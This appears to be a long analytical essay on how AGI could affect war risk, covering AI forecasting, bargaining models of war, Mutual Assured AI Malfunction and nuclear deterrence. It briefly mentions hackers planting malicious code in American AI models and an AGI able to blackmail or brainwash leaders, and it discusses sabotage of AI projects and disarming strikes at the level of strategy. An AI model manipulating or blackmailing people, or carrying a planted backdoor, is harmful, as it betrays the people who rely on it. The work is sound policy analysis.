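Sarah Kreps makes a more ambitious case in her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks that most crises escalate because rivals misread each other's signals and limits, and that the uncertain years before AGI are therefore the most dangerous. She argues that AGI could help by acting as "cognitive infrastructure", a system for forecasting the consequences of a decision before anyone makes it. For example, a government considering a blockade could model how the blockade would affect politics inside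 the rival country and whether the fighting would spread to the rival's proxies.

Kreps considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. Instead, governments and companies would build their own simulators and agree on common tests, assumptions and output formats, while keeping their models and data private. Kreps argues that the sameness critics often complain about in AI writing and art would be useful in a crisis, because two governments with similar forecasts would at least have a common starting point for talks.

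Rivals would get much less from the simulation if each kept its best information out of it. For example, two countries, A and B, might appear from public facts to have even chances in a war. A has secretly tested a jammer and now gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning. B has secretly laid mines and gives itself 65 per cent. These estimates add up to 135 per cent, although each side has reasoned correctly from what it knows. Better private forecasting could even cause such a disagreement. With poorer tools, each country might have failed to work out how much its secret improved its chances, and both estimates would have stayed near 50 per cent.

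If the two secrets are independent evidence, combining them gives A about a 56 per cent chance. A shared simulation could calculate that figure, but A would have to reveal the jammer, and B could then build something to defeat it. A could instead announce its 70 per cent estimate without revealing the jammer, but both sides would gain by exaggerating, so neither would have much reason to believe the other.

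Kreps recognises part of this problem. A country that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out, and China might prefer secrecy. Kreps proposes small steps that each side can verify, relying on their shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The proposal also depends on governments knowing roughly how capable each other's models are, which is doubtful while companies keep their best models internal. An error in a shared simulator could also lead both governments to agree on a wrong forecast. The proposal looks most useful for questions where neither side has much to hide, such as how a blockade would affect food prices.

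### Why deception may gain more than observation

Military rivals have strong reasons to deceive intelligence agencies, a problem that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament rarely face. Edward Geist's book on AI and nuclear war is the main statement of the view that AI may help deceivers more than observers. Geist thinks more sensors would not provide total awareness, because the limits of reasoning under uncertainty put it out of reach (Karadeniz 2025, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*). A review of the book uses the heading "More Data Is Not the Answer" (Lin 2025, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*). Geist describes "fog-of-war machines" that would combine AI-generated fake images and recordings with false signals and radar deception.

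For example, an army might have 50 air-defence batteries and 1,000 decoys. The observer's software recognises 95 per cent of the real batteries but also mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for real ones. It reports about 48 batteries and 100 decoys, so only a third of its targets are real. Halving these mistakes would raise the share to about half, but the army could bring it back down to a third by building another 1,000 decoys. The outcome depends on whether decoys cost less than software improvements. Geist expects fakery to be so cheap that it favours "those who seek to confound", according to a New Scientist review by Simon Ings, quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

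A rival that obtained the observer's forecasting system, or a similar one, could also test thousands of invented reports on it and keep the ones that moved the forecast the way it wanted. It might not need to fake anything. Once it learned that cancelling its troops' leave is a sign that it is about to attack, it could stop cancelling leave beforehand, or cancel it every month so that cancellations no longer helped predict an attack.

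The observer has some advantages too. To be convincing, a false radio signal has to agree with satellite photographs, rail traffic and soldiers' telephones, and software is good at finding contradictions among thousands of sources. Russia couldn't hide 175,000 troops, even though it could deny that it planned to invade Ukraine. Geist's argument is probably right about where particular units are and what a government intends, but weaker about the size of an army.

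According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks uncertainty about rivals could allow nuclear deterrence to hold, because an attacker would not know enough about a rival's forces to destroy them. But a government that can't trust its evidence may also assume the worst, as Air Force intelligence did about Soviet missiles.

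### When the rival's planner is new

De Neufville credits AI forecasters' success partly to their use of base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. If a rival has massed troops for 20 exercises and never attacked, the next build-up is probably an exercise too. Laplace's rule, which estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, gives a 1 in 22 chance of attack, or about 5 per cent.

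If the rival handed its planning to an AI system two exercises ago and the older cases no longer count, the same rule gives 1 in 4. Neither figure is quite right, because the same leaders still decide whether to go to war, and their past caution remains good evidence. But the analyst has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and can't do so from the record alone. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has said that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Human experts would also struggle to forecast the behavior of a planner they had never seen.

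A rival's AI planner could be easier to predict than a human staff if it used an open-weight model, because an analyst could run a copy of the model and see what plans it produced. The copy would be a good guide only if the analyst also knew what information and instructions the rival had given the original.

### Calibration and rare surprises

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still give no useful warning.

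If ten of 1,000 possible crises will happen, a forecaster who gives every crisis a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. Without any adjustment for difficulty, that forecaster scores 90 on ForecastBench's index, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide where to send troops. Another forecaster gives 20 of the crises a 50 per cent chance and the rest zero, and all ten that happen are among the 20. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and is much more useful to a government, yet scores only 93. The average hides the difference because 990 of the 1,000 forecasts are about crises that never happen.

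Errors are also hard to detect when events are rare. If a system puts the risk of war at 1 per cent on 100 separate occasions and no war follows, its record looks good. But if the true risk was 2 per cent each time, there was still a 13 per cent chance of no war. Testing the system on past wars wouldn't help much, because a language model has probably read how they ended. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent tests, also warns that when a system forecasts events that have already happened, its searches can turn up later information.

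Forecasters have a particularly poor record on AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In one of Alexander's examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, though some experts told Alexander that there was no real problem. An analyst estimating a rival's AI would rely on these forecasters for this kind of question.

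## Does uncertainty about a rival's AI make war more likely?

Governments will probably keep misjudging each other's AI for years, but such mistakes don't always lead to war. American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers for four years without attacking, while Russia's leaders underestimated Ukraine and invaded. The political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model, published in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), helps explain which mistakes are dangerous.

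Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, two governments that agreed on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. He then looked for reasons rational leaders might fail to settle, and two of them apply to AI. The leaders may disagree about who would win, or one side may expect to be much weaker later.

### Disagreement about who would win

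Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p, and whoever wins, the war inflicts losses of a on A and b on B. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both sides prefer peace if A's share of the territory is between p − a and p + b. With even chances and losses of 0.1 each, both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. As long as war inflicts some loss, there is a peaceful split that both sides prefer.

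Disagreement about p can eliminate this range. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1, and A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A will demand at least 0.6 of the territory, and B will concede at most 0.5, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than a + b. If war cost each side 0.2, A would settle for 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.6, so they could make a deal despite the disagreement.

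Overrating a rival makes a peaceful deal easier to find, while underrating one is more dangerous. Suppose A and B each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war, each would lose 0.1 of the value of the disputed prize by fighting, and each overrates the other's chance by 0.1. A would then settle for 0.3 of the prize, and B would let A have as much as 0.7. If both estimates were correct, the range of acceptable deals would be narrower, from 0.4 to 0.6. The United States overrated its rival in this way when it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Russia made the more dangerous mistake in 2022, when it underrated Ukraine.

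AI could easily lead rival states to overrate themselves. A government can find out what its own country's unreleased models can do, but it mostly sees its rival's public ones. If neither side allows for the other's unreleased models, both may think they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They think the risk could be especially great in a crisis, when leaders have to make quick decisions from huge amounts of AI-generated data.

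Doubt about one's own forces, by contrast, could make war less likely. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that commanders who can't tell whether an enemy has hacked their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides have this doubt, both will demand less, which Fearon thinks could be a mild force for peace.

War can also start when neither side is overconfident. Suppose B knows how good its military AI is and A doesn't. If the AI is good, A has a 0.4 chance of winning, and if it is poor, A's chance is 0.7. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute, B will concede up to 0.5 of it in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A can avoid war by demanding 0.5, or it can demand 0.8 and face war if B's AI is good. If A puts the probability of good AI at q, the larger demand is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q on average,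 which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. If A thought the two cases equally likely, it would therefore demand 0.8 and accept a 50 per cent risk of war.

B has the same problem as the country with the secret jammer. A would doubt a claim about B's AI that came without proof, but could use real proof to defeat the AI. Fearon attributes failed talks to this combination of private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

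A somewhat better estimate of B's AI can make war more likely. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's AI is good, it makes the smaller demand and there is no war. If an honest but inconclusive intelligence report lowers that figure to 40 per cent, A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. More evidence reliably helps only when it brings A close to certainty.

### A rival that will soon be stronger

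Two governments can agree about who would win today and still fight. If one will be much stronger next year, it can't convincingly promise not to use that strength, and the other may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they call a war started for this reason a preventive war.

Fearon worked out exactly when this happens. Suppose the two sides divide the territory's income every year, and A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. Each year counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1. This year's income is then 1 − δ of the total value, and the income from all later years is the remaining δ.

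If B fights now, it expects 1 − p₁ − b. If it waits, the most A can offer is all of this year's income. From next year, A will give B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p₂ − b. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₂ − b), and B attacks if fighting now is worth more than that. The condition simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ).

Here b is a share of the territory's total value. Fearon measures the cost, c, in years of income, so the right-hand side becomes c(1 − δ)². The formula assumes that B would do at least as well by fighting next year as by giving up everything.

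For example, suppose δ is 0.9, b is 0.1, and A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to B and waiting is worth at most 0.1, so B attacks. To prevent the attack, A would have to give B four times the territory's income this year. If A's chance instead rose by 0.05 a year for eight years, it would also reach 0.9, but B would never have a reason to attack. In the first year, A could prevent an attack by giving B 85 per cent of the income.

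With these numbers, B does better to attack if it thinks the chance of the jump is more than one in six. But if war would do B enough harm, B does better to wait even if the jump is certain. For example, if B's losses from war would equal half the value of everything at stake, fighting now would be worth nothing to it. War between nuclear powers could easily do that much harm, and Fearon expects this to remain true after AGI.

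Pruet and colleagues make a similar distinction between gradual and abrupt gains from AI. In their scenario, the country that leads in AI can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other country is permanently behind and can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the weaker country would lose by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country may expect more damage from waiting than from a war. In both cases the leader wants to stay ahead, because AI is valuable even without any threat. They add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's breakthrough.

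Better intelligence wouldn't remove the danger of preventive war. In Fearon's model both sides are fully informed, and one state attacks because it knows its rival is about to become stronger. A government that failed to notice a rival's approaching breakthrough would not have this reason to attack.

A binding promise would solve the problem, but the stronger side could break most promises later. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine any commitment the United States could make to reassure China before building artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would still bind the United States afterwards. One possibility would be to write into the AI's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a replacement without this rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Rendall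 and colleagues mention the more hopeful idea that AGI itself might let countries make binding commitments, but a frightened rival needs the promise before AGI exists.

### A long uncertain period or a fast race

In Kreps and colleagues, two contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps wants to shorten the uncertain years before AGI, which she considers the most dangerous. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period of uncertainty allows more chances to miscalculate, so quick and visible progress might be safer than slow and secret progress.

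Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that the main governments can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could help. She accepts that many secret systems just short of AGI, each with its own ways of failing, would make misjudgement more likely.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI progress is itself dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after long work on strategy, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel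 it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, although much of what he describes is preventive war, because the threat lies in the future.

Kreps mainly describes disagreement, while Brundage describes a sudden shift in power. Suppose misjudgement creates a 5 per cent risk of war in each year before AGI. Over eight years the total risk is about 34 per cent, so reaching AGI in one year would cut it to 5 per cent, as Kreps would hope. But if state A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in that one year, state B has a reason to attack that it wouldn't have if the same rise took eight years.

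Fast progress therefore helps most if rivals advance together and neither gains much on the other. Kreps's proposal also needs more openness than exists now, and openness would not calm a rival if it revealed that the leader was pulling away. Brundage has the stronger argument about a race with a clear leader, and the rapid growth of AI time horizons since both wrote in 2025 fits his timetable better than hers.

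### What leaders believe

A government will attack over AGI only if its leaders believe AGI is important enough to fight over. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another essay for Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability more than the actual pace or consequences of AI progress. He lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: unstoppable offensive weapons, near-perfect defences, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's politics. Leaders might attack if they wrongly believed in any of these, but not if they wrongly dismissed them all.

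Mueller argues that leaders who fear a rival's AGI will go to war only if they also decide that force is a good response. China might prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then steal or copy the results and put them to use more quickly. In that case, attacking the companies would destroy work China hoped to use. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

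But desperate states sometimes go to war despite terrible odds. Mueller's example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders might plausibly reach the same conclusion if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

A country can attack a rival's AI programme without starting an open war. Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination in his broad definition of preventive attack. Some of these take so few resources that an attacker might try them even with little chance of success. If success is worth a thousand times the resources used in a hacking operation, a 1 per cent chance of success makes it worthwhile, provided the victim doesn't find out who did it or doesn't retaliate. Mueller considers major war between great powers easier to deter than limited attacks like these, but a limited attack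 could grow into a major war.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply a set of political variables to three scenarios in which AGI creates pressure for preventive war. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms, and conclude that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this comparison to preventive attacks short of war.

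Fearon's condition doesn't fully explain why keeping a monopoly would be the more likely motive. Suppose a monopoly on AGI raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and that chance would fall back to 0.5 if B later built its own AGI. A then has about as strong a reason to attack before its chance falls as B has to attack before it rises. Keeping a monopoly may still be the more likely motive because A already has the AGI and can test it, while B has to guess whether A will succeed. A would also be fighting from a position of strength, so it might expect smaller losses.

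Delaney argues that even A might hold back, because it could suffer losses in a war it was certain to win. A war with China could divert resources from an AI-driven economic boom, cut off the gains from trade, and leave American cities at risk from any Chinese nuclear weapons that survived.

According to the AI newsletter Import AI, the study's emphasis on beliefs raises a dilemma. Telling leaders how powerful AGI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them to attack a rival who seemed close to building it. Mueller advises countries that lead in AI not to exaggerate its military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

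### Two models of the race

RAND researchers have also used game theory to study why countries might race towards AGI despite the risks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner gets a large benefit, and the loser gets a smaller one from using the technology later.

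To see how this works, suppose the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, and one that accelerates alone wins 80 per cent of the time. If the winner has rushed, its AGI does some harm to both countries. These numbers are only for illustration, but they lead to two quite different games:

| Choices | Payoffs if a rushed AGI costs each country 2 | Payoffs if it costs each country 4 |
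|---|---|---|
| Both go at a normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.8 for that country, 2 for the other | 5.2 for that country, 0.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 4 each | 2 each |

With a harm of 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. With a harm of 4, each prefers the normal pace unless it expects the other to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues found something similar. When leaders think the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

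*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in a single round the equilibrium is for both to choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting a country punish its rival in a later round. The threat of punishment is weaker, however, if the rival might win outright first.

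Root also found that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or letting terrorists get it, could make cooperation possible. Both models therefore suggest that countries have more reason to slow down if their leaders believe a rushed AGI would hurt them too. Neither model can be used to estimate how likely war is, because the results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

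Some strategists think rivals could use the threat of sabotage to prevent a dangerous race. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, that term described a condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

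Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals have reason to stop any state that tries to build superintelligence alone. That state may be able to dominate every other country if it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, and it puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore watch its projects and prepare to disable them. They might start by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this response has little to gain from the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivalry is already moving towards this form of deterrence, and that governments should make it more stable.

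In Fearon's model, the threat is supposed to convince A that its chance of winning will never reach 0.9, so B has no jump in that chance to fear. If A doesn't believe the threat and goes ahead, B must either back down or launch the preventive attack the arrangement was meant to avoid.

Nuclear deterrence is a weak comparison for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this point. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side in the Cold War threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, each side would threaten to attack before the other had used any force, which would give both a standing reason to start a fight in ambiguous circumstances.

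#### Seeing the danger in time

Sabotage can work as a deterrent only if rivals notice a dangerous project before it succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they might not. Rivals can count chips and data centres but could miss a better algorithm. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Rivals also have to watch many laboratories at once, some of them spread across several sites. Finally, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it could itself cause a crisis.

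A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, but China is only planning a national cloud-computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

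The more a government fears domination by a superintelligent rival, the more likely it is to attack when the danger isn't real. Suppose it thinks that domination would be five times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and that an attack would work. It should then attack once it sees more than a one in five chance that the danger is real. If it always attacked at that point, about four in five of its attacks would be mistakes.

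Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise much of this. They want rivals to communicate and to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run consumer services, and they expect AI to help with verification eventually. AI Frontiers replies that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

Delaney sets out arguments for each side, drawing partly on a response to critics that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published. One is that AI-driven acceleration would probably take months or years, slow enough for China to notice, especially since American companies are poorly protected against spies. Another is that a threat can work without a clear threshold. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

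Neither the United States nor China can be sure how close the other is to superintelligence, or even how close it is itself. A jet approaching the border between Russia and NATO is a poor comparison, because both sides can follow the jet on radar and see how close it is to the border.

Another difficulty is that MAIM fits best when AI improves quickly enough to give rivals a strong reason to attack but slowly enough for them to see the danger in time. Delaney thinks progress over months to years would qualify. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side ever faces a single moment of defeat. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest they too see the competition as gradual.

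#### Carrying out the threat

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. American and Chinese AI depends on hundreds of sites, and he argues that neither country could hit so many targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to block the attack.

Delaney lists several replies. Computing power is currently concentrated in a few places, and an attacker doesn't need to destroy all of them. Chinese hackers might plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to use those models in its armed forces. An attacker could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, to show that it was serious while leaving time to negotiate. But developers could move their work to fortified underground sites or spread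 the training of one model across many places.

Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so even a much weaker country can damage AI infrastructure. But a Chinese strike on American soil in peacetime would be a far larger step, because Iran was already at war and the data centres it hit were outside the United States.

Retaliation in kind may not deter such a strike. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare the problem to a chess exchange in which the side that is behind gladly trades a rook for a queen. If China were behind in the race, it might accept losing its own AI industry to destroy America's. The United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might doubt that it would follow through.

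MAIM also requires countries to leave their most valuable technology open to attack. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want data centres in remote places and cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals could see and sabotage projects without killing many people. American AI companies would be unlikely to welcome such a policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making AI infrastructure harder to disable.

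#### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney divides the question into three steps and gives rough personal probabilities for each. There is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. Adding ten percentage points to each step would raise the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15 per cent.

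The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is two-thirds of the chance that MAIM works. This outcome would not necessarily lead to war, because the United States might repair the damage and continue. Delaney's steps also affect one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

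## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence or speed up a crisis?

Governments hesitate to attack a nuclear power, or its AI programme, mainly because that country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI could weaken this restraint by helping one side find the other's weapons or shoot them down. Even if every weapon were safe from attack, AI could also lead to nuclear war if leaders had to decide too quickly or trusted an AI system that was wrong. Finding hidden weapons is mostly a physics and engineering problem, while bad decisions in a crisis depend more on how people use AI.

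### What a disarming strike requires

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear warheads, because a single surviving warhead can destroy a city. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the chance that none would survive is about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100). For an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 per cent against each.

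In practice, many of the warheads survive or fail together. A submarine carries many warheads, and an attacker who sinks it destroys them all. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might disable the whole arsenal or none of it. Links like these leave the average unchanged but transform the attacker's chance of complete success:

| How the attacker's successes are linked | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
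|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads, each found independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| Five submarines with 20 warheads each | 5 | 77% |
| One method that works on everything or nothing | 5 | 95% |

A government that knew only the average could not tell whether its ability to retaliate was nearly certain to survive or nearly certain to fail.

Nuclear powers guard against this by keeping several kinds of weapons, usually a combination of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. An attacker's chance of destroying all of them can't be higher than its chance of destroying the kind that is hardest to find. If it had a 30 per cent chance of sinking all the submarines, knowing the position of every missile silo and airfield would not raise its overall chance above 30 per cent.

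### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence

To threaten a submarine force, AI would have to pick out the faint noise of every submarine on patrol from the sounds of the sea, track them all at the same time and pass their positions to weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this might begin, with sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that could report submarines passing through and software that could predict where to search next. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project tried to train software to track submarines better than people do.

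Horowitz also explains why this may not get much further. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but small vehicles can't carry much power. Communicating under water is difficult, so a drone that heard a submarine might be unable to report it in time. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that physics limits how much usable engine noise reaches a sensor through churning seawater. Even much faster research wouldn't remove these limits. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a suggestion that navies expecting submarines to become easy to find at sea could move their missile submarines to lakes. The United States could use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal and China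 Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt submarines at sea.

A mobile launcher is a truck that carries a missile and hides by moving. Drones could watch roads for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with satellite images and intercepted signals almost immediately. An attacker who finds the truck this way still has to hit it. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover that area.

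With a delay of two minutes, the launcher could travel only 1.3 kilometres, and one warhead would be enough. AI therefore helps most if the attacker can keep watching until impact and redirect the weapon in flight. To do that, the attacker would need drones that can survive over a nuclear power's territory and watch all its launchers at once.

Missile defence has to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. If it stopped 90 per cent of them in the independent case above, the average number that got through would fall from five to 0.5, and the chance that none got through would rise from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent. A good first strike and a good defence together can therefore protect the attacker much better than either could alone, but the attacker would still face a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

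For missile defense, AI would have to distinguish warheads from decoys within minutes and assign interceptors to the warheads. A rival can respond by firing more missiles or using ones that change course unpredictably.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence reliable. Nobody can test a disarming strike at full scale. A strike that required 1,000 separate steps to work, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. A sensible plan would include spares, so the odds could be much better, but the attacker couldn't find out without starting a nuclear war. AI could run millions of simulated strikes, but the results would depend on assumptions about the rival's forces that nobody could check.

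The defender can also make the problem harder in many ways, such as building decoys and choosing routes at random. If a launcher's crew tosses a coin at each of eight road junctions, the launcher could end up in any of 256 places, and no AI can predict the route.

Missiles are also only one way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and suggests that a government facing a perfect missile shield could do the same with small nuclear devices. He thinks worries about American missile defence contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Horowitz notes that people still dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

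Fearon expects the effects of hacking to be temporary. An attacker who disabled a rival's command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired the system. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons themselves use fairly old technology and aren't connected to a network, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

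If Fearon is right, a country could lead the world in AI and still be unable to invade a much weaker nuclear power. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. AI could make a country much stronger in a conventional war without making it care more about what is at stake in a nuclear crisis.

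But nuclear weapons protect only the interests a country might plausibly use them to defend. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with AGI might win many more wars of that kind without attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for countries with large and varied arsenals, but a country with a few launchers and no missile submarines has fewer places to hide its weapons. Countermeasures also take time. If AI exposed a country's submarines within a year and replacing them took ten years, the country would have to rely on its other weapons in the meantime.

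### Fear of a strike that might fail

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even when such a strike isn't possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence. A government that believed its weapons could be found would keep its forces ready to launch at short notice and treat ambiguous signs as possible attacks. The same belief could also motivate preventive war.

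Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, even if a leader believes its chances of success have improved. He sees more risk when each side in a crisis fears the other is about to strike. Suppose a leader expects 60 enemy warheads to land if the enemy strikes first, but only 20 if the leader strikes first and destroys the rest. If the leader cares only about how many land, striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds one in three. If AI improves the leader's strike so that only five enemy warheads would land, the threshold falls to one in 12.

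Five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to wait. But the example shows that AI can make a crisis more dangerous well before it makes a disarming strike possible. The enemy can do the same calculation, and expecting an attack may make it more likely to attack.

Attempts to protect the weapons could be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib write that if the United States feared AI-guided drones could kill the president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, it could give launch authority to more people. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a remote stockpile large enough to damage the world's climate. Goldstein and Salib think steps like these would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

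Some of Fearon's examples have the same drawback. A bomb hidden in a rival's port might preserve deterrence, but a government that discovered one could easily conclude that an attack had begun. Fearon accepts that trying to restore a secure second strike could be expensive and create new dangers. Nuclear deterrence could therefore survive advanced AI while accidental nuclear war became more likely.

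### False alarms and shorter decisions

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. The system didn't use machine learning, but officers using an AI version would also have to decide when to believe an alarm.

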